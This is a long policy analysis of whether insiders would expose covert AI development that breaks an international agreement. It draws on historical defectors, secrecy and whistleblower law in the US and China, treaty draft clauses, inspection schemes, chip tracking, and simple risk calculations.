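Fear of the technology is easier to document. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

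The letter shows that many insiders worry about what they are building, but it is weak evidence that they would expose a secret program. Signing it was legal, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may only have wanted privacy, but if nearly a quarter withheld their names from a statement their industry's leaders had endorsed, far fewer would risk prison to expose a program. In the same list, 98 per cent of the signatories worked for four American companies, so it is very little evidence of what researchers in China would do.

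Foreign intelligence services have noticed these worries. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, advises his successors that many potential sources are conflicted about their AI work. He writes that some will respond to the traditional appeal to help the West beat China, while others will see that contest as trivial compared with the danger of AI itself and will want to hear that only the United States can develop it carefully. A researcher who agreed to help for that reason would be an agent and face an agent's penalties, even if their motive was the same as a whistleblower's.

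*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* found that most of the spies in the Manhattan Project acted from ideology. Theodore Hall, for example, approached the Soviet Union in 1944, at 19, because he did not want it to face nuclear blackmail after the war. An AI researcher who feared that one government would dominate the rest could reason the same way. The paper also lists nationalism, money and a belief in open-source software as possible motives for AI spies. Nationalism would probably discourage disclosure in most cases, since people who want their country to win have a reason to keep its secrets.

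### Evidence that is easy to copy and easy to forge

Vanunu had to smuggle a camera into Dimona and take photographs during night shifts, but an AI engineer could copy a training log, an order for chips or an internal message in seconds. The insider would not need to take much. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project because Moscow wanted to build the bomb, whereas an inspector would mainly need to know where the computers are, how many there are and what they are training. Inspectors don't need tacit knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that spies find this kind of knowledge hard to pass on.

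Forgery has also become easier. Mulligan warns that someone who wants money from an intelligence agency can use a language model to invent plausible colleagues, organisation charts and reports, and can now generate supporting photographs and documents. Until recently, fabricators rarely produced such supporting material without an intelligence agency's help. Kamel exposed a forged Iraqi nuclear report by pointing out its mistakes, but a forger with a good model would make fewer.

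A newspaper or inspectorate would therefore have less reason to trust a leaked log than the Sunday Times had to trust Vanunu's photographs. It would have to check the log against evidence the source could not invent, such as the site's electricity use, records from a chip supplier or the account of a second insider. The Soviet Union similarly received the American plutonium bomb design from two spies, which gave it confidence that the FBI had not planted a false one.

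The most convincing proof would be the model itself. If it could do things that no declared model could, the government would find it very hard to dismiss the story as a hoax. But anyone who received a copy would also have the technology that the agreement was meant to limit. Mirzayanov faced the same dilemma over the Novichok formulas.

### How many people would need to know?

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do part of the work of AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November 2026:

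| Time a person would need | Done without help, March 2026 | Done without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not measure ability alone. It also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If the median answer is right, about 3,000 people with agents could now do a project that would have needed 5,000 without them.

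Automation may reduce the number of employees faster than the number of useful witnesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People in those roles would know what a secret program was for. Biopreparat could have replaced thousands of technicians with machines and still needed institute directors like Pasechnik. The number of directors could also fall if AI agents learn to plan research. Mulligan accepts that human sources become less valuable as fewer people have access to secrets.

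Most of the remaining staff might not recognise a violation. Anyone who sees a machine for spraying plague germs has reason to be suspicious, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a chatbot. Technicians would replace the same chips and repair the same cooling pumps in both.

Even an engineer who knew what the computers were doing might not know that it was forbidden. An agreement might, for example, require governments to declare any site with more than a certain number of H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The offence would then be leaving the site out of a declaration that the engineer never sees. Some of Biopreparat's scientists also did not know that a treaty banned their work. A public register of declared sites would help, because employees could check whether their building was on it.

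The government could also use AI to watch insiders who know about the program. Security services have long collected more recordings and camera footage than their officers could examine. Mulligan expects AI to search this material, recognise faces and pick out unusual journeys, including those made weeks before anyone became suspicious. Inside the project, similar software could review every file employees opened and every message they sent, so copying the evidence would be quick but hard to hide.

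Mulligan sees a limit to this. A security service cannot check every paper cup dropped in a city for a memory card meant for a spy, but it can check every cup that a suspected intelligence officer drops. A secret project with 500 researchers would give the service a similarly short list of people to follow.

### What the Soviet rate would mean for an AI project

If an AI project had Biopreparat's rate of about 2.2 defections per million person-years, the chance of at least one disclosure would be:

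chance = 1 − e^(−rate × people × years)

A project with 500 people lasting three years amounts to 1,500 person-years, which gives a chance of about 0.3 per cent that an insider would expose it. With 5,000 people and five years, or 25,000 person-years, the chance is about 5 per cent. If automation cut the larger project to 3,000 people, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. The table also gives the chance at higher rates from the Soviet and Russian cases.

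| Source of the rate | Disclosures per million person-years | 500 people, 3 years | 5,000 people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Biopreparat staff | 2.2 | 0.3% | 5% |
| All Biopreparat staff, top of the 95% interval | 8.2 | 1.2% | 19% |
| Mirzayanov's institute | 14 | 2% | 30% |
| Holders of the Soviet "F" clearance | 290 | 35% | Over 99% |

The rate for "F" clearance holders is suitable only if everyone in the AI project knows its real purpose, as those holders did. Everyone in a small research team of 500 might well know, in which case the 35 per cent figure is more appropriate than 0.3 per cent. However, the 35 per cent figure is based on one defection, and its interval runs from about 1 to 81 per cent. A project with 5,000 employees would almost certainly not tell all of them its real purpose.

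For the larger project to have an even chance of a disclosure, the rate would have to be about 28 per million, roughly 12 or 13 times the Biopreparat rate. At Vector, the Soviet virus institute, only one employee in 140 had "F" clearance. If one in ten people on the AI project knew its purpose, 14 times Vector's share, the project would reach the necessary rate even if each of them was no more likely to speak than a Soviet scientist with that clearance.

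It might be hard to keep the number lower than that. Researchers make progress partly by discussing results, and the best ones would want to know what they were working on. Harris and Harris found Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to what the leading labs were about to do. During a tour of one lab, a researcher discreetly took one of the Harrises aside to talk about the lab's security. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the Manhattan Project could not be choosy about its scientists. It needed physicists, so it hired Klaus Fuchs, who had been a Communist activist in Germany. A government in a hurry to build advanced AI might similarly hire people whose loyalty it doubted.

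On the other hand, a government would not choose the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Those who most feared the technology would probably refuse to join, and security officers would try to reject any who applied. The people who did join could tell themselves that rival governments were cheating too. The KGB told Biopreparat's staff this about the Americans, and an AI project's managers could easily say the same about a rival, because outsiders cannot readily see what its computers are doing.

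The government would also have to keep the secret for less time. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik left, but AI develops so fast that a secret project might achieve its aim in one or two. Even an insider who was horrified on the first day would need time to collect evidence and find someone to trust. At the Biopreparat rate, the chance that any of 500 people would expose the project within a year is about 0.1 per cent.

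A government that used a few hundred carefully screened people for a year or two could probably expect them to stay silent. It could be much less confident if it employed thousands and let hundreds of them know the program's purpose. In either case, somebody would have to believe the insider and act, so the chance that a disclosure stopped the program would be lower than any figure in the table.

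### Can an AI researcher leave the country?

China began restricting AI researchers' travel before there was any agreement it could break. In March 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American rivals with its R1 model, DeepSeek's staff began handing their passports to the company. The official reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web calls the practice an informal exit ban without judicial review, and says it is often unclear whether the company or the government has imposed it.

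The restrictions became broader in 2026:

- In March, officials summoned two founders of the AI company Manus to Beijing, questioned them about its sale to Meta and told them they could not leave China. Both lived in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).
- By May, founders, researchers and executives doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad, Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, wrote, citing another Bloomberg report.
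- On 1 July, new rules on foreign investment restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes.
- On 15 September, China introduced exit bans for people suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules "in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security". ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the wording from a state newspaper.
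- Later that month, InternetUA relayed a report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

Beijing apparently wants to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology and hiring the people who develop it. None of these reports suggests that Beijing is hiding a program from inspectors. But the same controls would block the escape routes earlier insiders used. An AI executive who needs permission for every trip could not easily slip away as Pasechnik did, or send family ahead as Chang did. One who left relatives behind would be in Amiri's position.

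The Manus case also shows that living abroad does not protect someone who goes home when officials call. Still, The Next Web expects the travel limits to become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

The United States does not collect the passports of researchers at private AI companies. But staff on a secret government project would need security clearances, and since 2017 people with access to classified information have generally needed approval for private trips abroad. They can lose their clearance and their job for breaking that rule. The government can also revoke a passport on national security grounds. In 1979 it revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's operations, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision two years later. Even so, an American insider who had not yet attracted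 suspicion could probably still board a plane.

### Whom can the researcher lawfully tell?

The US president can classify scientific and technical information that the government owns or controls if its release would damage national security. Nuclear weapons data are secret by statute from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, but no such statute covers AI. A government-run AI project would therefore be secret because officials had classified it.

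Executive Order 13526, which set out the modern classification rules in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal a violation of the law. But an insider who exposes such a violation could still be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects information "relating to the national defense" and has no exception for programs that break a treaty. American courts have not let leakers argue in their defense that the public needed to know, and American law has no equivalent of the German rule that excludes illegal secrets.

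The insider could lawfully complain inside the government, under rules that would depend on the agency in charge. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the intelligence agencies or protect federal employees who give classified information to the press. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

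That law did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 did, but they require employees to seek a remedy within the executive branch rather than in court. Complaints also reach Congress through officials who may not want to pass them on. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Publicity about the complaint helped get it to Congress in the end, but a classified AI project might never get such publicity.

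*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that any US government project to build AI as capable as people should include a channel for dissent. A representative would speak for the researcher raising a concern, who could stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the concern, not just record it. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Currently, a contractor who reports a public danger generally has to show that it is "substantial and specific" to be protected.

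An internal complaint channel would help a researcher who thought a model was unsafe and that the managers had missed the problem. It would help much less if the president had ordered the project to break an international agreement, because the complaint would go to people who already knew. The proposed board, which would have legal authority from Congress, might object, but its members would also be bound by secrecy.

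Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would forbid employers to punish people who report AI dangers, security failures or violations of federal law to their managers, federal authorities or Congress. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue. The bill lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

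The bill would address a real problem at private companies. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. But the bill is designed for ordinary employers and does not authorise anyone to release classified information. It also does not protect disclosures to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

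A Chinese researcher would have even fewer places to take a complaint. China has no opposition in parliament and no independent courts, and the Communist Party controls the domestic press. The researcher could report a local manager who had broken the rules without permission. But if the party's leaders had approved the program, every official who received the complaint would answer to them.

### What is the penalty for going outside?

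When American prosecutors charge someone for leaking to the press, they usually use a section of the Espionage Act that carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. Giving defence secrets to a foreign government, with reason to believe that they will harm the United States or help another country, carries up to life in prison and in some circumstances the death penalty. An American newspaper that published the story would have strong constitutional protection that its source would lack.

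China's criminal code punishes anyone who supplies state secrets to organisations or individuals abroad. The maximum sentence is normally life in prison, but courts can impose the death penalty if the harm is especially serious. The law covers leaks to publishers as well as to governments. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a journalist in her seventies, to seven years in prison for sending a Communist Party document to a media company abroad.

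A scientist in the United States would therefore have a better chance of reaching the public and would probably face a shorter sentence for doing so. The difference is smaller for someone who goes directly to the inspectors of an international agreement. A prosecutor in either country could treat an inspector as a foreigner with no right to the secret, unless the agreement and the country's own laws allow the disclosure.

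## Whistleblower provisions in proposed AI agreements

No international agreement limits AI development yet, so clauses to protect insiders exist only in researchers' drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds whistleblower protections in five. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, lists four ways to check on AI developers: whistleblower protections, human audits, software records and hardware that reports how it is used.

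### A treaty that forbids retaliation

The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit some 2025 models had already passed. A technical body would do the monitoring, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the main decisions.

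Article X of the draft protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member government credible information about a violation. It covers employees, officials, contractors and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates put at risk by the disclosure. Members may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison these people, or restrict their movement. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not apply to such disclosures.

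Article X would go much further than the laws that earlier insiders faced. It would protect someone who takes evidence of an arms control breach straight to the deceived treaty partner, who still risks a treason sentence under German law. It would also protect people like Chang and Pasechnik, who told foreign governments about programs that broke a treaty. In the United States, Congress would have to change the Espionage Act before a defendant could rely on this protection with any confidence.

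The clause would not have covered Vanunu or Mirzayanov because they went to the press, which Article X does not mention. The omission is understandable, since a newspaper might print a dangerous training method along with the evidence. But publicity got Mirzayanov out of prison, and an insider whose report the coalition ignored would have no protected way to take it further.

The "good faith" requirement could also exclude useful witnesses. Hussein Kamel had directed Iraq's concealment of its weapons programs and fled after a family feud, so Baghdad could easily have argued that he did not qualify. Article X does not name anyone to settle such a dispute.

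### Who would enforce the ban?

A government that wants to punish an insider also runs the police, the courts and the prisons. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower itself a violation, and the Executive Council can respond with extra monitoring, a demand that the offending state give up AI hardware, or a call for sanctions. These penalties fall on the state after the harm, and none of them frees an imprisoned whistleblower. If the United States or China were the offender, it would also help judge its own case.

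Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects an informant whose own government retaliates. Their clause would at least give other governments formal grounds to object. When Russia prosecuted Mirzayanov, the American ambassador could only say publicly that it seemed strange. Under the draft, the United States could have lodged a complaint that Russia would have had to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days.

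The clause also makes an insider's arrest possible evidence of a violation. Colleagues and relatives notice when an engineer disappears, even if inspectors cannot find the hidden data centre. Russia confirmed that Novichok existed by putting Mirzayanov on trial, and a state that prosecuted an AI insider would similarly risk confirming what the insider had disclosed.

A government can evade a ban on retaliation by hiding the punishment or the reason for it. Iran held Amiri for years without announcing his conviction. After Vanunu's release, Israel prosecuted him for talking to foreigners, an offence that on its face had nothing to do with Dimona. A ban works best against a government that cares about its standing in the agreement and has courts or journalists who might discover the real motive, but such a government is already less likely to abduct people.

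### Visits that reveal nothing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take a different approach, which is to keep the state from learning who talked. They note that encrypted messaging is little help to someone whose computer the employer has compromised or whose screen is on camera. They suggest meeting in person instead:

- The verifying side secures a building near the AI developer's offices.
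- The agreement obliges the inspected state to send relevant employees there regularly.
- Every visit lasts equally long, whether or not the visitor reports anything.
- Inspectors ask only questions that both sides have agreed on, and visitors may not hand over models, data or code.

Visitors could also check what their employer had declared by reading the relevant declarations on a computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. This would help an engineer who knows what her data centre does but does not know that the government left it out of its declaration.

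Such a system would have helped Pasechnik a great deal. He waited for permission to travel abroad, but routine visits would have let him speak in Leningrad and return to work the same afternoon. The system would also have helped the Iraqi scientists. Only 14 people gave the main inspectorate private interviews in Baghdad, and the government knew who they were. They would have attracted much less attention if dozens of people had visited each week.

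These visits rely on the inspected state to supply the visitors. Biopreparat's institutes operated openly as makers of vaccines and medicines, so inspectors could have asked for their directors. But a wholly undeclared AI project has no official staff, so its researchers would not be on the state's list.

As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. If the state left people out or sent impostors, any member of the group could report it. A hidden data centre also needs builders, maintenance workers, purchasing staff, and suppliers of chips and power. Some of them work for well-known companies whose employees could be on the visiting list. Even a sales clerk who knows nothing about AI training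 can give inspectors a lead by reporting a large order from an unfamiliar customer.

Large suppliers create a practical problem because the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ about 100,000 people. Sending only the most relevant people would make the visits manageable but miss some witnesses. Baker and colleagues also concede that a state might divide the work so thoroughly and choose such loyal staff that everyone involved would lie.

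One proposal predicts that automation will further reduce the number of witnesses to violations, and suggests requiring AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could have this behaviour removed, but the engineers who removed it would then know something was wrong. The idea is ingenious, but it depends on training that developers cannot yet make reliable.

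Confidential visits would also fit badly with another part of Article X. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body protect whistleblowers' identities but also pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Inspectors could remove a Chinese engineer's name from her report before Beijing saw it, but the contents might still identify her. Even if 200 people had visited that month, there would be only five suspects if only five of them could have known the fact she reported. The simplest fix would be to withhold a tip from the accused state at least until inspectors have reached the site.

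### Asylum, secure channels and rewards

Insiders who cannot rely on staying anonymous need a safe place to go. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They rate whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, assuming strong political will. That seems right for opening an office and issuing visas, but they do not explain how the channels would withstand surveillance, which is the problem that Baker and colleagues' guarded building tries to solve.

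Article X would require members to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families. This guarantee would improve on the American system that resettled Chang, where officials decide case by case whether an insider is useful enough. It might have helped Vanunu in 2004, when Norway rejected his asylum request partly to protect its relations with Israel. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplement, because it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution and may not clearly cover someone who reported an AI program.

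Asylum does not help people who cannot leave their country. Article X provides for travel documents and secure transit, but a foreign travel document does not oblige a border guard in Beijing or Moscow to let its holder leave. The ban on restricting movement is meant to address this, but it also depends on the home government to obey. The protection would help most when an insider was already abroad but their family was still at home. Amiri, for example, had money and safety in the United States but no way to bring out his wife and son.

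*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes financial rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on the program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money played a part in 27 per cent of the 30 mostly American whistleblower cases described earlier, even though rewards were rarely available.

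The American program pays rewards out of fines, but a government caught training a forbidden model may never pay a fine. Coalition members would have to fund the rewards themselves or adopt something like Leo Szilard's old plan to charge the accused state. Rewards would also let that state accuse whistleblowers of acting for money. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their draft text, noting that people might see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

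To discourage invented stories, Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only when inspectors can independently confirm their allegations. This is sensible, but it rewards only reports of violations. Hussein Kamel's most valuable statement was that Iraq's weapons were gone. Such a scheme would have rewarded him for revealing the hidden launchers and blueprints, but not for this information, which might have prevented a war. To get accurate information, an inspectorate should also find a way to reward truthful reports that a suspected site has no violations.

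### Interviews with an official in the room

Most proposals also provide for interviews, which do not require the insider to come forward first. Scher and Thiergart want them held in neutral settings, with guarantees of the interviewee's safety. Later proposals are less protective. Under Article IX of the 2025 draft, the United States and China would interview researchers, and the researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher repeats the idea in 2026.

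The home state has a reason to monitor interviews, since a foreign interviewer could use them to recruit a spy or collect trade secrets. But Iraqi officials who sat in on interviews in the 1990s intimidated the interviewees, and Resolution 1441 later let inspectors exclude such officials. The agreed list of questions that Baker and colleagues propose looks like a better solution, because the state can ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors kept to the list, without anyone sitting in on the interview.

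Baker and colleagues also expect interviews to catch people who do not intend to reveal anything, because members of a group that has agreed to lie may contradict each other. That is plausible for a large group that has had little time to prepare. Relying on machines to detect lies would be dangerous. Scher suggests research into lie detection but acknowledges that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. A police state, for example, would certainly want to use them to identify scientists who had spoken to inspectors.

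Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly declare that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence, even under orders, and encourage people to report such projects. This would be easier to carry out than some of his other suggestions and might achieve more. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about activities outside the agency's charter. Some Biopreparat scientists, by contrast, did not know that a treaty banned their work. Even if a leader issued such a declaration and ran a secret project anyway, the staff would know that the project was illegal, and anyone who reported it could quote the leader in their defence.

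### From a tip to an inspection

A protected report achieves little unless someone can act on it. Article X lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council agrees, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. Each member's territory is limited to 20 such inspections a year, so the Council could not investigate every rumour.

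This would have improved greatly on what happened after Pasechnik defected, when the Soviets had fourteen months to prepare for visitors. It would have worked less well if the Soviet Union had held a seat on the Council, because a challenge inspection needs consensus. Under the proposed text, China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory.

A government's veto of an inspection would still give the other members some evidence of guilt. It would be better evidence than the refusal of an Iraqi scientist who was afraid to be interviewed, but it would not be proof, because a military site may contain legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right.

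Governments do not always use their power to inspect. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request challenge inspections, which the inspected member has no right to refuse, but that none has ever done so.

Even a 24-hour deadline may be too slow for some violations. Suppose that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. The time a secret cluster needs to reach the limit is then:

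time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit on training at very different levels:

| Limit on a training run (operations) | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 (one other proposal) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 (two other proposals) | 8 years | 10 months |

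An insider would have little chance to report a three-day training run that breaks the lowest limit before it finishes. But the same draft also prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, even before any training begins. Building a secret data centre takes far longer than such a run, so the people who build and equip it would have more time to give a useful warning than the researchers who use it.

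Insiders may also stay silent because they fear what could follow an inspection. Article XII allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that is trying to build superintelligence. Members would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, but an engineer who reports an undeclared building could still expose her colleagues inside to an air strike. Iranian scientists already have reason to fear that nuclear disclosures could lead to such attacks. A promise to evacuate the site before any attack might bring more people forward, though the attacker would lose the element of surprise.

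### Tips, chip records and satellites

Most of the proposals rely mainly on counting chips and use insiders to catch what the count misses. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be identified. They expect further work to trace all but around a million of the remaining 4.5 million, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

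Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Satellites can reliably find an unconcealed data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection becomes much harder below that size. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The smallest cluster that satellites reliably find is about 600 times the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

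These estimates are uncertain because the 10,000 figure rests on a single public study and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not investigate deliberate concealment in much depth. They recommend whistleblower programs as a complement when facilities are deliberately concealed, but warn that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of every kind.

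At first sight insiders add very little. Suppose that chip records and satellites each have an even chance of exposing a secret project. An insider has a 5 per cent chance, the figure that the Biopreparat rate gives for 5,000 people over five years. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 76 per cent

Without the insider, the figure is 75 per cent. But this calculation treats the three kinds of evidence as interchangeable. A gap in the chip records doesn't show where the missing chips are, and a satellite image doesn't show what a building is for. An insider can connect the two by identifying the building that holds the chips.

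Bayes' rule gives a better idea of a tip's value, again with invented numbers. Suppose inspectors think there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular warehouse contains a secret cluster. They then receive a tip that is 20 times as likely if the cluster exists as if it does not. The chance rises to about 17 per cent, which may not persuade a council to use one of its 20 inspections. If they also learn that a large shipment of chips disappeared nearby, which is 10 times as likely if the cluster exists, the chance rises to about 67 per cent.

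The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Someone who had heard about the missing shipment could invent a tip to fit it, and the inspectors would then count the same fact twice. They should therefore hesitate to publish gaps in the chip records, and should promptly ask informants for details that the records do not contain.

Secret research, unlike large training runs, may leave almost no evidence except what people can report. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. He considers that amount effectively undetectable. He ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to find or prevent covert projects, though he calls the ranking informal.

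### The covert project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, AI companies publish all their research, and each side can destroy the other's computers if the deal collapses. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

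In a reply to a reader, a team member said that one branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The covert project therefore has about 0.5 per cent of the computing power used for research, so the team expects it to progress slowly. The assumed size is fairly generous to the cheat, because a cluster that large on a single undisguised site would be 50 times the size of the smallest that satellites reliably find.

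Publishing all research would also help insiders recognise a violation. An engineer at Biopreparat could believe that secrecy was normal for defence work. If every legitimate AI project had to publish its methods, an order to keep them secret would suggest a violation.

The same openness could help a covert project catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post about the plan, discusses a case in which researchers publish a way for models to keep learning on the job, which would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Another critic argued that the plan does nothing to stop someone finding a far more efficient learning algorithm, which would make the 0.5 per cent figure much less reassuring. A team member called this overstated, because the plan tries to slow such discoveries and get most of its progress from larger training runs. A project that needs fewer chips probably also needs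 fewer people, which would leave fewer insiders who could expose it.

*Additional research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess and says that many members of the team had different intuitions.

A further criticism of all these proposals is that officials must still interpret the evidence that monitoring produces. They have to decide whether a gap in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and they may prefer the convenient answer. When Mirzayanov's book appeared, the American government told its delegates to avoid discussing it. Members of an AI inspectorate could be just as reluctant to discuss an accurate tip.

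### Deterrence through uncertainty

Scher and colleagues argue that whistleblower protection can work even if nobody uses it, because the possibility of a report deters cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest a related approach to monitoring in general, in which some methods are public, so that experts can test them, and others are secret, so that a government planning to cheat cannot be sure what it has to evade.

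A simple rule shows how high the risk must be. Let G be what the leaders would gain from a successful secret project, C what exposure would cost them, and p the chance of exposure. Cheating is a bad bet when:

p × C > (1 − p) × G

If a government would lose five times as much from exposure as it would gain from success, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds about 17 per cent. For a project of 500 people who all know its purpose, the Soviet evidence implies a chance of about 1 to 81 per cent over three years. That range is nearly useless to an inspectorate deciding how far to rely on insiders, and the government planning the project cannot tell whether its own risk is above or below 17 per cent.

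Leaders do not always respond to uncertainty with caution. The Soviet leadership greatly expanded its germ weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and relied on secrecy and the KGB to keep thousands of employees quiet. It also had little reason to fear the consequences, since the treaty had no inspectors. Raising the penalty for violations, through sanctions that other governments would actually impose, may therefore deter more than a small increase in the chance of detection.

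A government worried about leaks can also run a secret project with fewer people, divide the work more strictly and watch staff more closely. These measures slow research, so fear of whistleblowers can delay the project even when nobody talks. The delay will shrink as AI agents take over more of the work.
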